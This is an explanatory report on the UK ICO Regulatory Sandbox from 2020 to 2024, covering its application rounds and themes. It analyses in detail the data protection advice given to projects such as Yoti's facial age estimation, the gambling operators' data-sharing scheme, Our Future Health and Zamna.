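# The UK ICO Regulatory Sandbox after its pilot: application rounds, themes and AI projects, 2020–2024

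## How the Sandbox works and what each application round asked for

The Regulatory Sandbox is a free advisory service for organisations building products or services that use personal data in new ways. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the United Kingdom's data protection regulator until September 2026, opened it as a pilot in 2019. Since 2020 the ICO has invited projects on themes it chooses, which it calls areas of focus. Participants work with ICO staff for up to a year, while the design can still change, and the ICO then publishes an exit report on what they did and concluded together. The Sandbox does not suspend any law. A "statutory sandbox", which would grant time-limited exemptions from data protection rules, would need new legislation.

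### The legal terms

The rules come mainly from the Data Protection Act 2018 and the UK GDPR, the version of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation that Britain kept after Brexit. Most duties fall on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data. Organisations that decide this together are joint controllers, while a processor only handles data on a controller's behalf. Any use of personal data needs a lawful basis under Article 6 of the UK GDPR, such as consent or legitimate interests. More sensitive "special category" data, such as health data, also needs a condition under Article 9. If a planned use is likely to put people at high risk, the controller must write a data protection impact assessment (DPIA), which sets out the risks and ways to reduce them.

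It is often hard to tell whether data counts as personal. Pseudonymised data is still personal data because it can be linked back to a person using additional information. Data that cannot be linked back to a person is anonymous and does not count as personal. Privacy-enhancing technologies (PETs) let organisations use data while revealing less about individuals. In secure multiparty computation, for instance, several organisations calculate a joint result without showing one another their records. The Children's code, also called the Age Appropriate Design Code, is the ICO's set of 15 standards for online services that children are likely to use.

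### From expression of interest to exit report

Start-ups, large companies, charities and public bodies can all apply. In its call for 2024 entrants, the ICO (2023) required products to be innovative and to offer a demonstrable benefit to the public. The public benefit test dates from the pilot, when the ICO defined it by breadth (how many people gain) and depth (how much they gain). The ICO's *Regulatory Sandbox Insights Report 2024* (2024), a review of 14 later projects, uses the wording "breadth or depth", so a project that helps a small group a great deal can pass. Under the ICO's *Sandbox terms and conditions*, the product must also either not have launched yet or be about to grow significantly. Until it leaves the Sandbox, it may use people's data only for a pilot, for internal development or for tests and demonstrations.

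An organisation first sends the ICO an expression of interest with its aims and timescale. Staff sort these, talk to the promising candidates and invite some of them to apply formally. For the 2024 intake, the ICO took expressions of interest from 4 October to 31 December 2023, reviewed them until 7 February and then began sending invitations. Places open one at a time as earlier participants leave, so a successful applicant may have to wait.

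*What will happen if our application to the Sandbox is successful*, a page of the ICO's guide for applicants, describes the next steps. A member of the Sandbox team meets the organisation, asks how well it knows data protection law and which points it finds unclear, and agrees a plan with it within four weeks. The plan sets objectives, tasks and dates, and includes a way to shut the project down at any point with as little harm as possible to the people whose data it uses.

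After that, most of the work is reading and talking. The ICO's *What will be included in our bespoke Sandbox plan* lists methods such as early workshops with designers and developers, step-by-step walkthroughs of a proposed use of data, and informal comments on draft DPIAs, privacy notices and data sharing agreements. The ICO's *Regulatory Sandbox beta review* (2021), its account of the pilot, describes how staff helped Jisc, a not-for-profit body that serves universities and colleges, to write a DPIA covering the risks that universities generally face, leaving each university to work out its own particular risks. The ICO does not provide computing infrastructure, data or money to buy data, and it will not deal with other regulators on a participant's behalf.

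Participants must let the ICO publish that they are taking part, may not tell anyone else without its written consent, and may not market the product as "ICO-approved". Failing twice to deliver preparation papers on time or to a reasonable standard can count as a material breach and end the engagement. Either side can also leave with two weeks' notice. Engagements last up to 12 months, according to the ICO's *Early exit strategy*, though the ICO can extend them. The ICO drafts the exit report, and the participant comments on it before publication. These reports are therefore good evidence of how the ICO interprets the law in a particular case, but much weaker evidence that a product worked or that the advice made a difference.

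### What "comfort from enforcement" covers

On entry, each participant receives a statement of "comfort from enforcement". In it, the ICO promises that if the participant accidentally breaks data protection law while developing or testing its product, the ICO will talk to the participant and establish the facts before deciding whether to act. The ICO expects action to be unlikely against a participant that had identified and reduced risks, reported any breach immediately, acted on the advice it received, stopped the offending use of data and dealt with the ICO's concerns in good time.

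This falls well short of immunity. Participants must still comply with the law in full, including by reporting any reportable data breach within 72 hours. The ICO's advice does not bind the courts, other regulators or the ICO itself, which undertakes only to take its earlier views into account. The advice also does not affect the rights of third parties, so customers whose data the product mishandled keep any legal claim they have. After the project ends, the ICO will count past participation in an organisation's favour when it considers enforcement, unless the organisation withheld important information.

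A participant can separately ask for a "statement of regulatory comfort" about its product's compliance when it leaves. The ICO decides on these requests case by case. Such views can be cautious. In its published conclusions from the pilot, the ICO said that FutureFlow, a start-up that analyses flows of money for signs of crime, had a platform that appeared likely to process data securely and without breaching the law, based on what staff had seen. The ICO reported that this view still helped the company develop partnerships outside the Sandbox.

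### The pilot and its lessons

The Sandbox began as an item in the ICO's first technology strategy, as ITPro reported in *UK data watchdog draws up plans for 'data protection by design'*. The ICO consulted in autumn 2018, opened applications in March 2019 and by September had chosen ten participants. Biometric Update's *Biometric travel and reducing algorithmic bias among projects chosen* reported 64 applications, while the ICO's later review gives 65. The projects ranged from facial recognition for passengers at Heathrow Airport to a housing ministry scheme to match public records on private renting in Blackpool. Six months in, the COVID-19 pandemic delayed all ten participants, nine of which completed their exits between June 2020 and March 2021.

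The pilot's themes were deliberately broad. Afterwards, the ICO decided to choose narrower themes that served its own strategic aims and to revise them from time to time. These became its areas of focus. The ICO introduced the expression of interest after some applicants asked for an initial screening, so that nobody would put substantial resources into an application that was going to fail. It also stopped admitting participants in a single batch.

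The pilot also showed that many organisations misunderstood basic concepts. Some could not tell whether they were controllers or processors, especially in projects with many partners. Others assumed that data became anonymous once they had encrypted or hashed it (hashing turns a name or number into a fixed code), although an organisation that keeps the key can still identify people. The ICO made these points standard items in later Sandbox plans. It linked its continued interest in data sharing to the Blackpool project, where several public bodies had to work out who was responsible for what.

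### The calls and their themes

| Call | Areas of focus | Reasons the ICO gave |
|---|---|---|
| November 2020 | Children's code; data sharing, particularly in health, central government, finance, higher and further education, and law enforcement | Help organisations to apply the new code, and learn what guidance they need; show that the law is no barrier to proportionate sharing |
| July–August 2021 | Innovative technologies, such as PETs and distributed ledgers; data sharing in the same sectors | Support the digital economy while protecting people's rights; data sharing as before |
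| September 2022 | Revised list, probably with biometrics; by May 2023 also four emerging technologies and exceptional innovations | Promote lawful uses of biometrics and gather lessons for guidance |
| October–December 2023 | Emerging technologies; biometrics; exceptional innovations | Deal with privacy risks early, and develop the ICO's views on new technologies |
| September–November 2024 | The same three | Supply practical cases on the trends in the ICO's yearly technology forecast |

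The ICO described in detail what it wanted under its 2020 themes. *Our key areas of focus for the Regulatory Sandbox 2020-2021* lists problems under the children's theme, including how to explain a connected toy's use of data to a child when the toy has no screen, and how to protect players from grooming in conversations within a game. For data sharing, the ICO wanted projects with large public benefits that also carried high risks or involved sensitive data. Ian Hulme, then the ICO's director of regulatory assurance, told Research Live, in *ICO sandbox to focus on children’s privacy and data sharing*, that he was looking for viable projects "that have the potential to be transformative". For the more technical 2021 theme, the ICO asked for PETs that could effectively anonymise data, and for distributed ledgers (shared records, such as blockchains, maintained by many parties), where it is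 often unclear who the controller is and how people can exercise their rights.

The ICO's 2024 Insights Report dates all three of these early themes from August 2021, but two of them are older. The ICO's 2021 review dates the call on the Children's code and data sharing to November 2020. Great Britain's Gambling Commission gives the same month for its own acceptance in its summary of the ICO's *Regulatory Sandbox Phase 1 Outcome Report* (2021), so the first invitations may well have gone out a little earlier. The ICO updated the list and added innovative technologies in August 2021, although its *Latest news*, a dated log of Sandbox events, puts the reopening in July. The Insights Report evidently applies the date of the last update to the whole list. The Children's code was not among the themes announced for 2021–22; its 12-month transition period ended in September 2021.

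The September 2022 revision is less clear, because the log for that month records new areas of focus and a new application form but does not list the areas. The best clue is an undated notice from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, titled *Biometrics is key focus area for ICO's regulatory sandbox*. According to the notice, the ICO wanted projects on biometrics (the use of faces, voices and other bodily or behavioural traits, often to identify people) in the public sector, education, recruitment and employee monitoring.

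Four technologies joined the list around the turn of the year: consumer health devices, the next generation of internet-connected objects, virtual and augmented reality, and decentralised finance, which uses blockchains to do without banks and other intermediaries. These were the subjects of the ICO's first Tech Horizons report, a forecast of technologies likely to matter for privacy within two to five years. The ICO published the report in December 2022 and invited projects on all four technologies in *Empowering people to foster trust in tomorrow’s technological advancements* (2023). By May 2023, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2023), the areas of focus were those four technologies, biometrics and exceptional innovations. Biometrics probably joined the list first, since the forecast came out three months after the September revision. The list brought in few projects at the start,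 and the log shows no new participant between August 2022 and November 2023.

On 6 September, the business advice site nibusinessinfo published a notice of the last call of the period, *Apply now for 2024 Regulatory Sandbox* (2024). The call closed on 30 November 2024. By then the second edition of the ICO's *Tech horizons report* had added eight technologies, including genomics, neurotechnology and quantum computing. A later list, the ICO's *Our current areas of focus for the Regulatory Sandbox*, has 15 technologies, and biometrics no longer has its own heading.

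None of these lists has artificial intelligence as its own area, so projects that relied on AI had to enter under another theme. Taylor Wessing explained that, for the first Tech Horizons report, the ICO preferred applied technologies to foundational ones such as AI. The 2021 list of PETs included privacy-preserving machine learning, and the second Tech Horizons report covered "personalised AI", meaning language models adapted to an individual user. The broadest category was exceptional innovations, for projects outside the listed technologies. Under the current definition, applicants need evidence that their idea is likely to be transformative, such as using data in a way not yet established in any industry.

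### What changed under John Edwards

When John Edwards succeeded Elizabeth Denham as Information Commissioner in January 2022, the main parts of the Sandbox were already in place. Inside Global Tech's *ICO opens beta phase of privacy regulatory sandbox* (2019) described comfort from enforcement, the tailored plan, informal advice and the statement of regulatory comfort when the pilot opened. The expression of interest, rolling admission and the first three areas of focus were also introduced before he took office. Of the 14 projects in the Insights Report, nine entered before January 2022. The other five joined between February and August 2022, before the ICO revised the themes of 2020 and 2021.

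Edwards launched his own programme, a three-year plan called ICO25, on 14 July 2022. In *John Edwards speech introducing ICO25*, Edwards (2022) called certainty and flexibility "the two pillars of what I offer to business". He had challenged his staff to save businesses at least £100 million over three years. He announced iAdvice, a fast advice service for innovators who wanted answers sooner, and said the ICO would look into binding rulings like those tax authorities give, in which a regulator states its position before a business acts. Such rulings would go further than Sandbox advice, which leaves the ICO free to change its position.

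Edwards did not mention the Sandbox in the speech. But in the plan itself, in the ICO's *Empower responsible innovation and sustainable economic growth*, the regulator committed to "continue" it and to introduce the quicker service alongside it.

The clearest change of Edwards's term was that the ICO tied the Sandbox's themes to its technology forecasts. His ICO25 plan committed the regulator to setting out its views on emerging technologies and named biometrics as a priority. *ICO releases second Tech Horizons Report commenting on eight priority technologies* (Air and Hunt, 2024) describes the Tech Horizons series as support for that plan, and in July 2024 the ICO said it would keep aligning the Sandbox's areas of focus with the latest edition. Under Denham, the ICO had mostly picked themes from problems organisations already faced, such as a new code or nervousness about sharing data, whereas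 under Edwards it looked for projects in fields it expected to become important. The change follows from Edwards's plan, but Stephen Almond, the director of technology, innovation and enterprise, spoke for the first forecast in January 2023, and it is unclear how far Edwards chose the themes himself.

Two administrative changes seem only to have coincided with his term. By July 2024 the Sandbox team had revised its governance group, the internal body that oversees projects, so that senior decision makers and subject experts were involved at the right time and advice stayed consistent across the ICO. The ICO had also begun surveying organisations that use its innovation services about their understanding of the law, their confidence and their savings. It had already asked participants for their views at three stages of the pilot.

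Edwards later spoke up for the Sandbox in the foreword to the ICO's 2024/25 annual report (2025), writing that "the biggest driver of regulatory compliance is ease of compliance" and giving the Sandbox as an example of work that helps organisations understand what the regulator expects. In March 2025, after Edwards consulted the Chancellor, Rachel Reeves, the ICO also promised to pilot a new sandbox regime, according to IAPP's *New ICO regulatory commitments aim to support economic progress*.

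He resigned in June 2026 after an independent workplace investigation found, in the ICO's (2026) words, that his behaviour "fell short of the conduct expected from a public official". On 30 September the Information Commission took over the ICO's functions, with the same role and powers but a board instead of a single commissioner, as the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (2026) announced in *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator*.

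## Services for children and young adults, 2020 to 2023

Within a week in November 2020, the ICO admitted three companies to the Sandbox under the Children's code theme: Yoti, which estimates people's ages from their faces; Seers, which makes cookie banners; and FlyingBinary, which was planning an online service for patients with eating disorders. The Sandbox had reopened in August, according to the companies' exit reports. All three had to fit a service to a child's age, and each determined that age in a different way. A fourth company, Good With, joined in April 2021 under the data sharing theme. It was designing a financial app for 18- to 24-year-olds, who are too old for the code to cover.

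### Estimating a child's age from a face

Under Standard 3 of the code, an online service can either establish users' ages with a certainty that suits the risks or give every user the protections meant for children. Yoti, a digital identity company, sells a way to check age without identity documents. It wanted to extend this to ages 6 to 12 to help keep children's games and forums safe.

According to the ICO's *Regulatory Sandbox Final Report* (2022) on Yoti, the software first finds the face in a picture. It then converts each pixel into numbers and passes them through a neural network, whose layers each do simple calculations on the results of the previous layer. The last layer produces the estimated age. This takes 1 to 1.5 seconds, and Yoti says it keeps no image afterwards. Yoti trains the network on pictures of people whose ages are already known, and the training process keeps the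 adjustments that bring the estimates closer to the right answers. The network is not given instructions to look for particular features, such as wrinkles or grey hair.

Yoti therefore needed many pictures of young children. It had planned to get them through GoBubble, a maker of virtual classroom software, and to test the finished system on a tournament platform run by the British Esports Association. Both partners dropped out during the pandemic, and the trial did not happen. Yoti instead asked parents to upload a photo of their child to a web portal, with the month and year of birth, and give explicit consent. It also sent consent forms to parents at a network of South African schools through Be In Touch, a family digital wellness organisation. ICO staff helped make the consent and privacy notices easier for children to follow, and Yoti revised its DPIA to cover the new training. The ICO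 did not advise on the data protection implications of the South African collection.

In October 2021 Yoti published an average error of 1.28 years for ages 6 to 12 and said the model worked well across gender and skin tone. The ICO reported this as Yoti's claim and described no test of its own. The error had not shrunk by July 2025, when Yoti (2025) put it at 1.3 years. It also varied, from 1.1 years for both boys and girls in the first of Yoti's three skin-tone groups to 1.3 for boys and 1.5 for girls in the third. The software correctly placed 99% of children aged 6 to 12 under 13, according to Biometric Update's *Yoti shows further facial age estimation accuracy gains ahead of OSA deadline*. That percentage covers the whole age band, but mistakes are most likely among 12-year-olds, who are closest to the threshold.

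### When biometric data is special category data

Under the UK GDPR, biometric data is personal data produced by technical processing of someone's bodily or behavioural characteristics that allows or confirms their unique identification. It becomes special category data only if an organisation uses it "for the purpose of uniquely identifying" a person. If age estimation involved special category data, anyone using it would need an Article 9 condition, such as explicit consent.

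This question was not in Yoti's original Sandbox plan, but it came up during the project and the ICO and Yoti added it. In October 2021, the company publicly disputed an ICO opinion on age estimation, insisting that its technology "does not create or use biometric facial geometry" (Biometric Update, *Yoti says no biometric data in age estimation tech*).

The ICO assumed that the data was biometric, since whether it was would make little difference to Yoti's duties, and considered only the purpose for which Yoti used it. Yoti's software sorts people by age without working out who they are, so the ICO concluded that its age estimation did not involve special category data. Live facial recognition, by contrast, compares faces with a watchlist to find particular people, and every face template it compares is special category data, even if it matches nobody. The ICO based its conclusion on Yoti's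 own account of the software, and told the company to record its reasoning and evidence in its DPIA.

The conclusion did not fit the ICO's published guidance, so the ICO changed the guidance. It had told organisations that biometric data would be special category data "in the vast majority of cases". Anyone who used biometrics to learn something about a person, make a decision about them or treat them differently had to comply with Article 9. An age check can do all of those things. In the revised text, the ICO replaced "the vast majority of cases" with "many cases" and described such uses as only "likely" to amount to unique identification. An organisation that thinks its use is an exception must explain why in its DPIA, with a risk analysis and evidence. If it finds a high risk that it cannot reduce, it must consult the ICO before it starts.

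The change turned a flat rule into a presumption that an organisation can rebut. It could help any company whose software sorts faces or voices into groups without recognising anyone, although the company has to make the case itself. The new wording was still in the ICO's *What is special category data?* in June 2025. The ICO's later guidance, *Biometric recognition*, uses the term "biometric recognition" for all situations where biometric data is special category data.

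Yoti has since lost a related argument in Spain. In March 2026 the Spanish regulator, the AEPD, fined it €950,000 in a case about its Digital ID app, not age estimation, according to Biometric Update's *Spain’s AEPD fines Yoti $1.1M for biometric data handling violations*. When someone opens an account, the app compares a selfie with a stored template. Yoti argued that this only authenticated users and did not uniquely identify them, but the AEPD disagreed. Yoti has begun an appeal. The ICO's revised guidance also lists authentication among the uses likely to need an Article 9 condition, so the two regulators seem to agree on this point.

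### Making it harder for a child to pose as a parent

Seers took the cruder approach of asking children their age. Its existing product manages cookie consent for websites, and the company was designing a version for children. In the UK, children can consent to an online service's use of their data from the age of 13. A parent has to consent for younger children, unless the service is a preventive or counselling service.

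The ICO's *Regulatory Sandbox Final Report* (2021) on Seers describes a series of cookie consent banners. The visitor first picks an age band. If the answer is under 13, the website can turn the child away, or explain what cookies are and ask the child to hand the device to a parent, who presses a button marked "I am a Parent/Guardian". The next banner asks for consent in words suited to the age group, and the last lets people choose individual cookies.

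This design did not stop a child from pressing the parent's button. The ICO advised Seers to make it harder for a child to consent in a parent's place. The banner should first prompt the child to get an adult, and could then ask for the parent's age, followed by their year of birth, to check that the two match. These steps would probably stop a small child or one in a hurry, but a ten-year-old who could work out a matching birth year would get past them.

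The opening question has the same weakness, because a child can pick an older age band. The ICO told Seers that this made the tool unsuitable for websites with age-sensitive content, and that riskier content should have stronger age checks. Seers planned to add a third party's age check to the tool's second version, after leaving the Sandbox.

ICO staff also objected to a line about cookies "enhancing" the user's experience, because it was too vague for anyone to give valid consent to. They advised that cookies and adverts a site does not strictly need should be off by default for children. Seers was probably a processor, so the websites that bought the tool would be responsible for these choices. The ICO did not know enough about how the finished product would work to decide whether the banner was a "cookie wall", which shuts out people who refuse cookies and so makes any consent invalid.

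Seers revised its design in response to the comments on wording and drafted a DPIA that its clients could use as a model. The ICO did not report whether Seers added the extra steps for parents.

### Developmental age and data sharing in acute cases

FlyingBinary's service, "lookafterme", was meant to supplement treatment for conditions such as anorexia and bulimia. A clinician recommends it, and the patient browses the web while logged in. According to the ICO's *Regulatory Sandbox Final Report* (2022) on FlyingBinary, an AI system scans each page the patient requests, assesses its likely emotional effect and compares this with a threshold, which is a set of numbers that stand for human emotions. Patients with the same type of condition start with the same threshold, and the clinician can adjust it as treatment goes on. If the system finds a page risky, it covers the page with a warning,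 and the patient can skip the page or view it anyway. The AI does not keep learning from the patient.

FlyingBinary planned separate versions of its service for ages 8 to 12, 13 to 17 and 18 and over. It would assign patients to a version by their developmental age, as assessed by their clinician, rather than their date of birth. The versions differ in how simply they explain the use of data, how much control parents have and how easy the passwords are to remember. The ICO thought developmental age was a good foundation, since children of the same age can differ widely in what they understand, but warned that a clinician might assess it wrongly. To reduce the effect of such a mistake, the ICO and FlyingBinary discussed how to let every patient open the explanations written for the other groups.

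The harder issue was who else would see the data. lookafterme keeps a log of every page requested, with the time, the AI's assessment and what the patient did next. Under Standard 9 of the code, a service must not disclose a child's data without a compelling reason, taking account of the child's best interests. At first, FlyingBinary had all sharing off by default, except that in acute cases the service would have to send data to the clinician. ICO staff, who acknowledged they were not health experts, helped the company consider whether an acute case was a compelling reason, and FlyingBinary then dropped the exception.

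In its 2024 review, the ICO cited this redesign as proof that the bar for a compelling reason is high. This is weak evidence, because FlyingBinary made the choice itself and the ICO never ruled that compulsory sharing would break the code. In the same review, the ICO counts safeguarding as a compelling reason, and a clinician could well argue that sharing news of an acutely ill child's relapse falls under it.

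The ICO also had doubts about FlyingBinary's plan to rely on patients' explicit consent to use their health data. People may not feel free to refuse something their clinician recommends, and it is even harder to be sure that children's consent is valid. The ICO suggested looking at other Article 9 conditions, including the one for health and social care. It agreed that FlyingBinary and the clinic would be joint controllers when a clinician enrolled a patient.

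The ICO used the project to test its "best interests framework", a tool that helps organisations check their plans against the United Nations Convention on the Rights of the Child. FlyingBinary worked through an early version and considered, for example, how explanations at several levels of detail could respect both a parent's role and a child's growing ability to decide alone. Its comments on presenting the framework and spotting risks in an unfamiliar setting influenced the version the ICO published.

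### Health details that nobody asked for

Many 18-year-olds have hardly any credit history, so Good With designed an app to give them a "financial readiness score". Lenders could consider this alongside an ordinary credit score if the user agreed to share it. The ICO's *Regulatory Sandbox Final Report* (2023) on Good With lists three sources for the score. Bank transactions, obtained through open banking, would count most. The AI would also analyse conversations with a chatbot and progress through a course on money, which included psychometric tests of traits such as impulsivity.

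Good With originally planned for users to speak to the chatbot. The ICO pointed out that recording voices could be intrusive and that the company would have to justify it. Good With switched to typed messages, which it thought would work just as well.

People can type anything into a chatbot. Someone asking how to budget may mention depression or a pregnancy, which is special category data that Good With did not want or need. The company planned to remove such details automatically. When the ICO asked how, it found that the system had to store a message briefly before it could erase part of it. Storing and erasing data both count as processing, so the safeguard needed a lawful basis and, for health details, an Article 9 condition, which Good With struggled to find.

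The ICO's provisional answer was explicit consent. Before chatting, users would see a notice explaining the redaction and the reason for it, then actively agree to the redaction in a clear statement. Good With also had to tell users what not to type and document its rules on what the system would erase. The consent would cover only deletion. To use a remark about depression to point someone towards a support service, for example, the company would have to reassess its legal grounds.

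Consent is only valid if people can refuse it, and the ICO had already warned Good With against making consent a precondition of the service. Relying on consent seems workable here because the chatbot was optional, so users who refused could still use the rest of the app. It would be harder for a service that is only a chatbot. The ICO later advised more generally that an organisation should choose its Article 9 condition in advance if it can reasonably foresee people volunteering sensitive details. A cancer information service that joined the Sandbox in 2024 faced the same problem.

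Good With could also create health data by inferring from the psychometric tests that a user was anxious or stressed. Under the ICO's guidance as updated in April 2024, an organisation that sets out to make such an inference is processing special category data, however unsure it is of the result.

The score raised further questions that the project could not settle. People have a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, and whether that right applied depended partly on how much human judgement lenders would use. The ICO warned that details such as an address or occupation could act as proxies for health or gender and lead to indirect discrimination. It told Good With to test whether the score would steer people towards loans they could not afford, or exclude people who could afford them. It also asked for neutral wording in the privacy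 settings, because the company believed that users who shared more data would benefit more, and so had a reason to nudge them to share it. The ICO saw only early designs and said that Good With still had more to do to comply with the law.

### After the Sandbox

In 2022 the social media platform Yubo announced that it would use Yoti's product to check the ages of all its users, according to Biometric Update's *UK regulator, California lawmakers tackling children’s online data privacy challenges*. In October 2026 Yoti added age verification through bank accounts in Australia, according to McConvey (2026) in *Yoti adds ConnectID bank verification to its age assurance product in Australia*.

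One of Yoti's original Sandbox aims, using age estimation to support parental consent, has fared worse. This use might have closed the gap in a design like Seers's. In 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission voted 4–0 against approving the method for this purpose under American children's privacy rules, though it left room for a new application, according to Biometric Update's *FTC passes on biometric age estimation approval request from Yoti and partners*. The shortage of pictures that led Yoti to turn to parents and schools also persists across the industry. The *Age Assurance Data Access Study* (2026), from Britain's science and technology department (DSIT), found problems with access to training and testing data. It describes facial estimation as the most widely adopted statistical way to estimate age.

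The other three products were much further from the market. FlyingBinary had chosen to finish its Sandbox work before writing any code, Good With was still making prototypes, and Seers had a second version to build. The ICO reviewed all four projects in July 2024 and did not report that lookafterme, the children's cookie banner or the financial assistant had launched.

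## Data sharing projects from 2020 to 2025 and what the ICO said they achieved

Most of the other ten projects in the ICO's 2024 review depended on organisations sharing personal data with one another. Gambling companies had told a House of Lords committee that the GDPR prevented them from sharing data, even to protect customers with a gambling problem. The ICO told the committee in March 2020 that the law did not prevent this, and in July the committee recommended that the regulator help the industry overcome the supposed obstacles. The Gambling Commission, which regulates gambling in Great Britain, joined the Sandbox that November.

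### How a name and date of birth become health data

Online gamblers hold three accounts on average, according to Wiggin's *Gambling Commission publishes update on the Single Customer View industry challenge*. If one company bans a customer who is in trouble, they can carry on betting with the others. People can exclude themselves from every online operator through GAMSTOP, but they have to sign up. In February 2020, the Gambling Commission challenged the industry to build a "single customer view", which would combine what different companies know about the same person, according to its *An update on the Single Customer View industry challenge* (2021).

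The Commission first proposed to the ICO that companies send data on customers' spending, playing time and behaviour to a shared system. An algorithm would turn the data into a risk score, and the companies would decide how to intervene. In its October 2021 report, the ICO said that such data could count as health data, depending on how certain the inference about someone's health was and whether a company drew it deliberately. The length of a session or the size of a stake would probably not count, but a risk score might. A company that intervened because it had inferred a health problem would be using health data.

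The Betting and Gaming Council, the industry's trade body, took over in February 2022 with six operators: Entain, William Hill, 888, Gamesys, Bet365 and Flutter. They set the risk score aside and began with a simpler scheme, which the ICO described in its exit report.

Suppose a customer tells a gambling operator's live chat staff that she is addicted to gambling. The staff check her statement against an agreed list of reasons, which also includes seeking treatment for a gambling problem and threatening self-harm. The operator closes her account and sends the other operators her first name, surname, date of birth, postcode, email address and mobile number, but not the reason. Each of the others looks for a matching customer and, if it finds one, closes that account for five years.

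The council argued that these details were not special category data, because customers could be added to the system for reasons unrelated to health. The ICO agreed that the six details might well be ordinary personal data in isolation. But the companies that receive them also know what the system is for. Another operator shares a customer's name only when it has decided that her gambling is so far out of control that it must ban her without warning. Medical bodies, including the World Health Organization, recognise gambling disorder as a mental health condition, so a company that receives her name can infer something about her mental health. The company then acts on that inference by closing her account.

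The ICO therefore advised the operators to treat both the reason and the six details as special category data, even though they could not be sure that any particular customer had a disorder. The simpler scheme shared far less data than the original concept, but it supported a stronger inference about customers' health because it was based on what they had said about themselves.

The project continued, and the operators could still rely on legitimate interests as their lawful basis if they also met an Article 9 condition. The ICO suggested the substantial public interest condition, using a provision in British law for safeguarding people at risk. It had also suggested a provision for protecting people's economic well-being, but this became less relevant in October 2022, when the operators removed debt and financial difficulty from their list of reasons. Customers can object to the sharing,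 and an operator that wants to continue must then give a stronger justification than its original one.

The ICO found that the draft privacy notice did not properly explain why a company might share someone's data or what could happen as a result, and that the retention policy did not justify how long the operators would keep the data. It also recommended that the operators consider privacy-enhancing technologies, including secure multiparty computation, for matching customers in future.

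After the design work finished in November 2022, the ICO ended the engagement without the live test it had planned to explore. It said the operators still had risks to deal with, and it wanted to free its staff for the new areas of focus. The operators later reported that they had dealt with the risks, but the ICO did not check this. It also did not review a later plan to tell the other companies why an account was closed if the company that closed it left the scheme or ceased to exist. The original design withheld that reason.

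The scheme, now called GamProtect, began a trial in February 2023 with four of the largest gambling businesses, according to SBC News (2023). The Racing Post's *Privacy watchdog backs plans allowing financial data to be shared* reported that some bettors distrusted the idea. No live data passed through the Sandbox, so the exit report contains no evidence of whether the scheme reduces harm.

### When consent is the wrong legal ground

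The charity Our Future Health entered the Sandbox in September 2021 with plans for the UK's largest health research programme. It wanted up to five million volunteers to give a blood sample for genetic analysis and answer questions about their health and habits. Approved researchers would study the data in "trusted research environments", secure computer systems that let them take out their results but not the personal data.

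Each volunteer would agree to take part, so the charity planned to rely on consent to collect and store the information, and on explicit consent for the health data. It planned to rely on legitimate interests and the Article 9 condition for scientific research when it later replaced people's identities with codes and opened the data to researchers.

The ICO had two main doubts about using consent for the first stage. Research ethics and the law of confidentiality may require a charity to ask people whether they want to join a study, but consent under the UK GDPR is a separate legal ground for using their data. If the charity combined the two requests, volunteers might not understand what they were agreeing to, and the data protection consent could be invalid.

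The other doubt was about withdrawal. People must be able to withdraw UK GDPR consent at any time. A volunteer who left Our Future Health could keep her data out of future studies, but the programme could not remove it from research that had already used it. The ICO warned that consent might therefore give only "the illusion of control".

Our Future Health switched to legitimate interests and the research condition for all these stages. It explained in its account of the project that it still has an ethical and regulatory duty to ask volunteers for consent to take part. But this consent is no longer its legal basis for using their data. The charity must instead show that the research is necessary and in the public interest, that it has suitable safeguards, and that volunteers' rights do not override its interests.

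The new grounds do not take away the volunteer's power to undo completed research, because she never had it, and they at least avoid promising it. The ICO did not review the charity's DPIA or a full version of its legitimate interests assessment, and did not confirm that the charity could meet the requirements in practice.

For a programme of this size, the result was also not especially novel. In its general guidance on research, the ICO separates the two kinds of consent in the same way and says that consent is usually not the most appropriate lawful basis, according to Stephenson Harwood's *Are we moving towards a more permissive UK framework*. Less obviously, if someone at a foreign university logs in to the charity's servers in Britain, this may count as an international transfer of personal data, even though the data stays on those servers.

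Crisis, a homelessness charity, led a group of local authorities' homelessness services that wanted a shared, county-wide list of everyone experiencing homelessness, with up-to-date information from each service. The ICO advised that people who need housing may not feel free to refuse consent, and that services might share their data even if they did refuse, to keep helping them.

### Following one passport record

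Our Future Health had assumed it and the researchers would be separate controllers. The ICO thought they might be joint controllers for some of the work, because the charity would choose which studies to approve and what data each could use. Zamna, a company that helps airlines check travel documents, had made a similar assumption about its customers. It also believed the records in its cloud were anonymous.

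The ICO described how Zamna's software makes those records. A passenger gives her passport details to an airline. The software, which runs on the airline's own systems, checks that the passport meets the requirements for her journey. It can then put the passport data through a cryptographic process to produce a key specific to her. It also creates a digital signature of the relevant data and encrypts it. Zamna calls this encrypted record a "signal".

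The airline sends the key and the signal to Zamna's cloud. The cloud cuts the signal into pieces and spreads them across several databases, using the key to locate them. A distributed ledger records a hash of the key and signal together, so airlines can later check that nobody has changed the signal.

When the same passenger flies with another airline in the network, that airline enters her passport details into its own copy of the software and generates the key again. The cloud uses the key to find the pieces and returns the signal, which the airline decrypts on its own systems. The airline learns whether her details match a document that an earlier airline accepted. It can also see when that earlier check happened and whether, for example, the data came from the passport's chip.

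Zamna cannot decrypt the signals. It said that it could not identify the passenger even if it had her passport, and argued that the signals were just random numbers to it. The ICO disagreed because the key picks out one person's records, and an airline can connect those records to her name using the passport data she provides. That passport data is the "additional information" in the legal definition of pseudonymised data, so the signals remain personal data.

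This left open whether the signals might be personal data for the airlines but anonymous for Zamna. The ICO accepts that the same information can be anonymous to one organisation and identifiable to another, but it ruled this out for Zamna because it considered the company a joint controller with the airlines.

The airlines wanted quicker checks and fewer fines for carrying passengers with the wrong documents, while Zamna wanted a large store of signals that would attract more airlines. But neither could create and store the signals without the other. Zamna decides which airlines can join the network and can stop airlines that leave from deleting the signals they created. The airlines decide whether to use signals, and whose data and which details go into them. The ICO therefore concluded that both help decide why and how the data is used, which makes them joint controllers.

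The argument starts with the airlines, which can plainly identify their passengers, and then depends on how much influence Zamna has over what happens to the passengers' data. This order keeps it from being circular, even though an organisation can only be a controller of personal data. If a company in Zamna's position has a say in the purpose for which data is used, it cannot escape data protection law by encrypting the data so that only its customers can read it.

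The ICO did not consider Zamna a joint controller for its other feature, a checklist of travel requirements, and thought it unlikely that Zamna handled personal data there. The airline sends Zamna only the route and dates of a flight, and Zamna returns the rules for that destination. The airline applies them to the passenger on its own systems.

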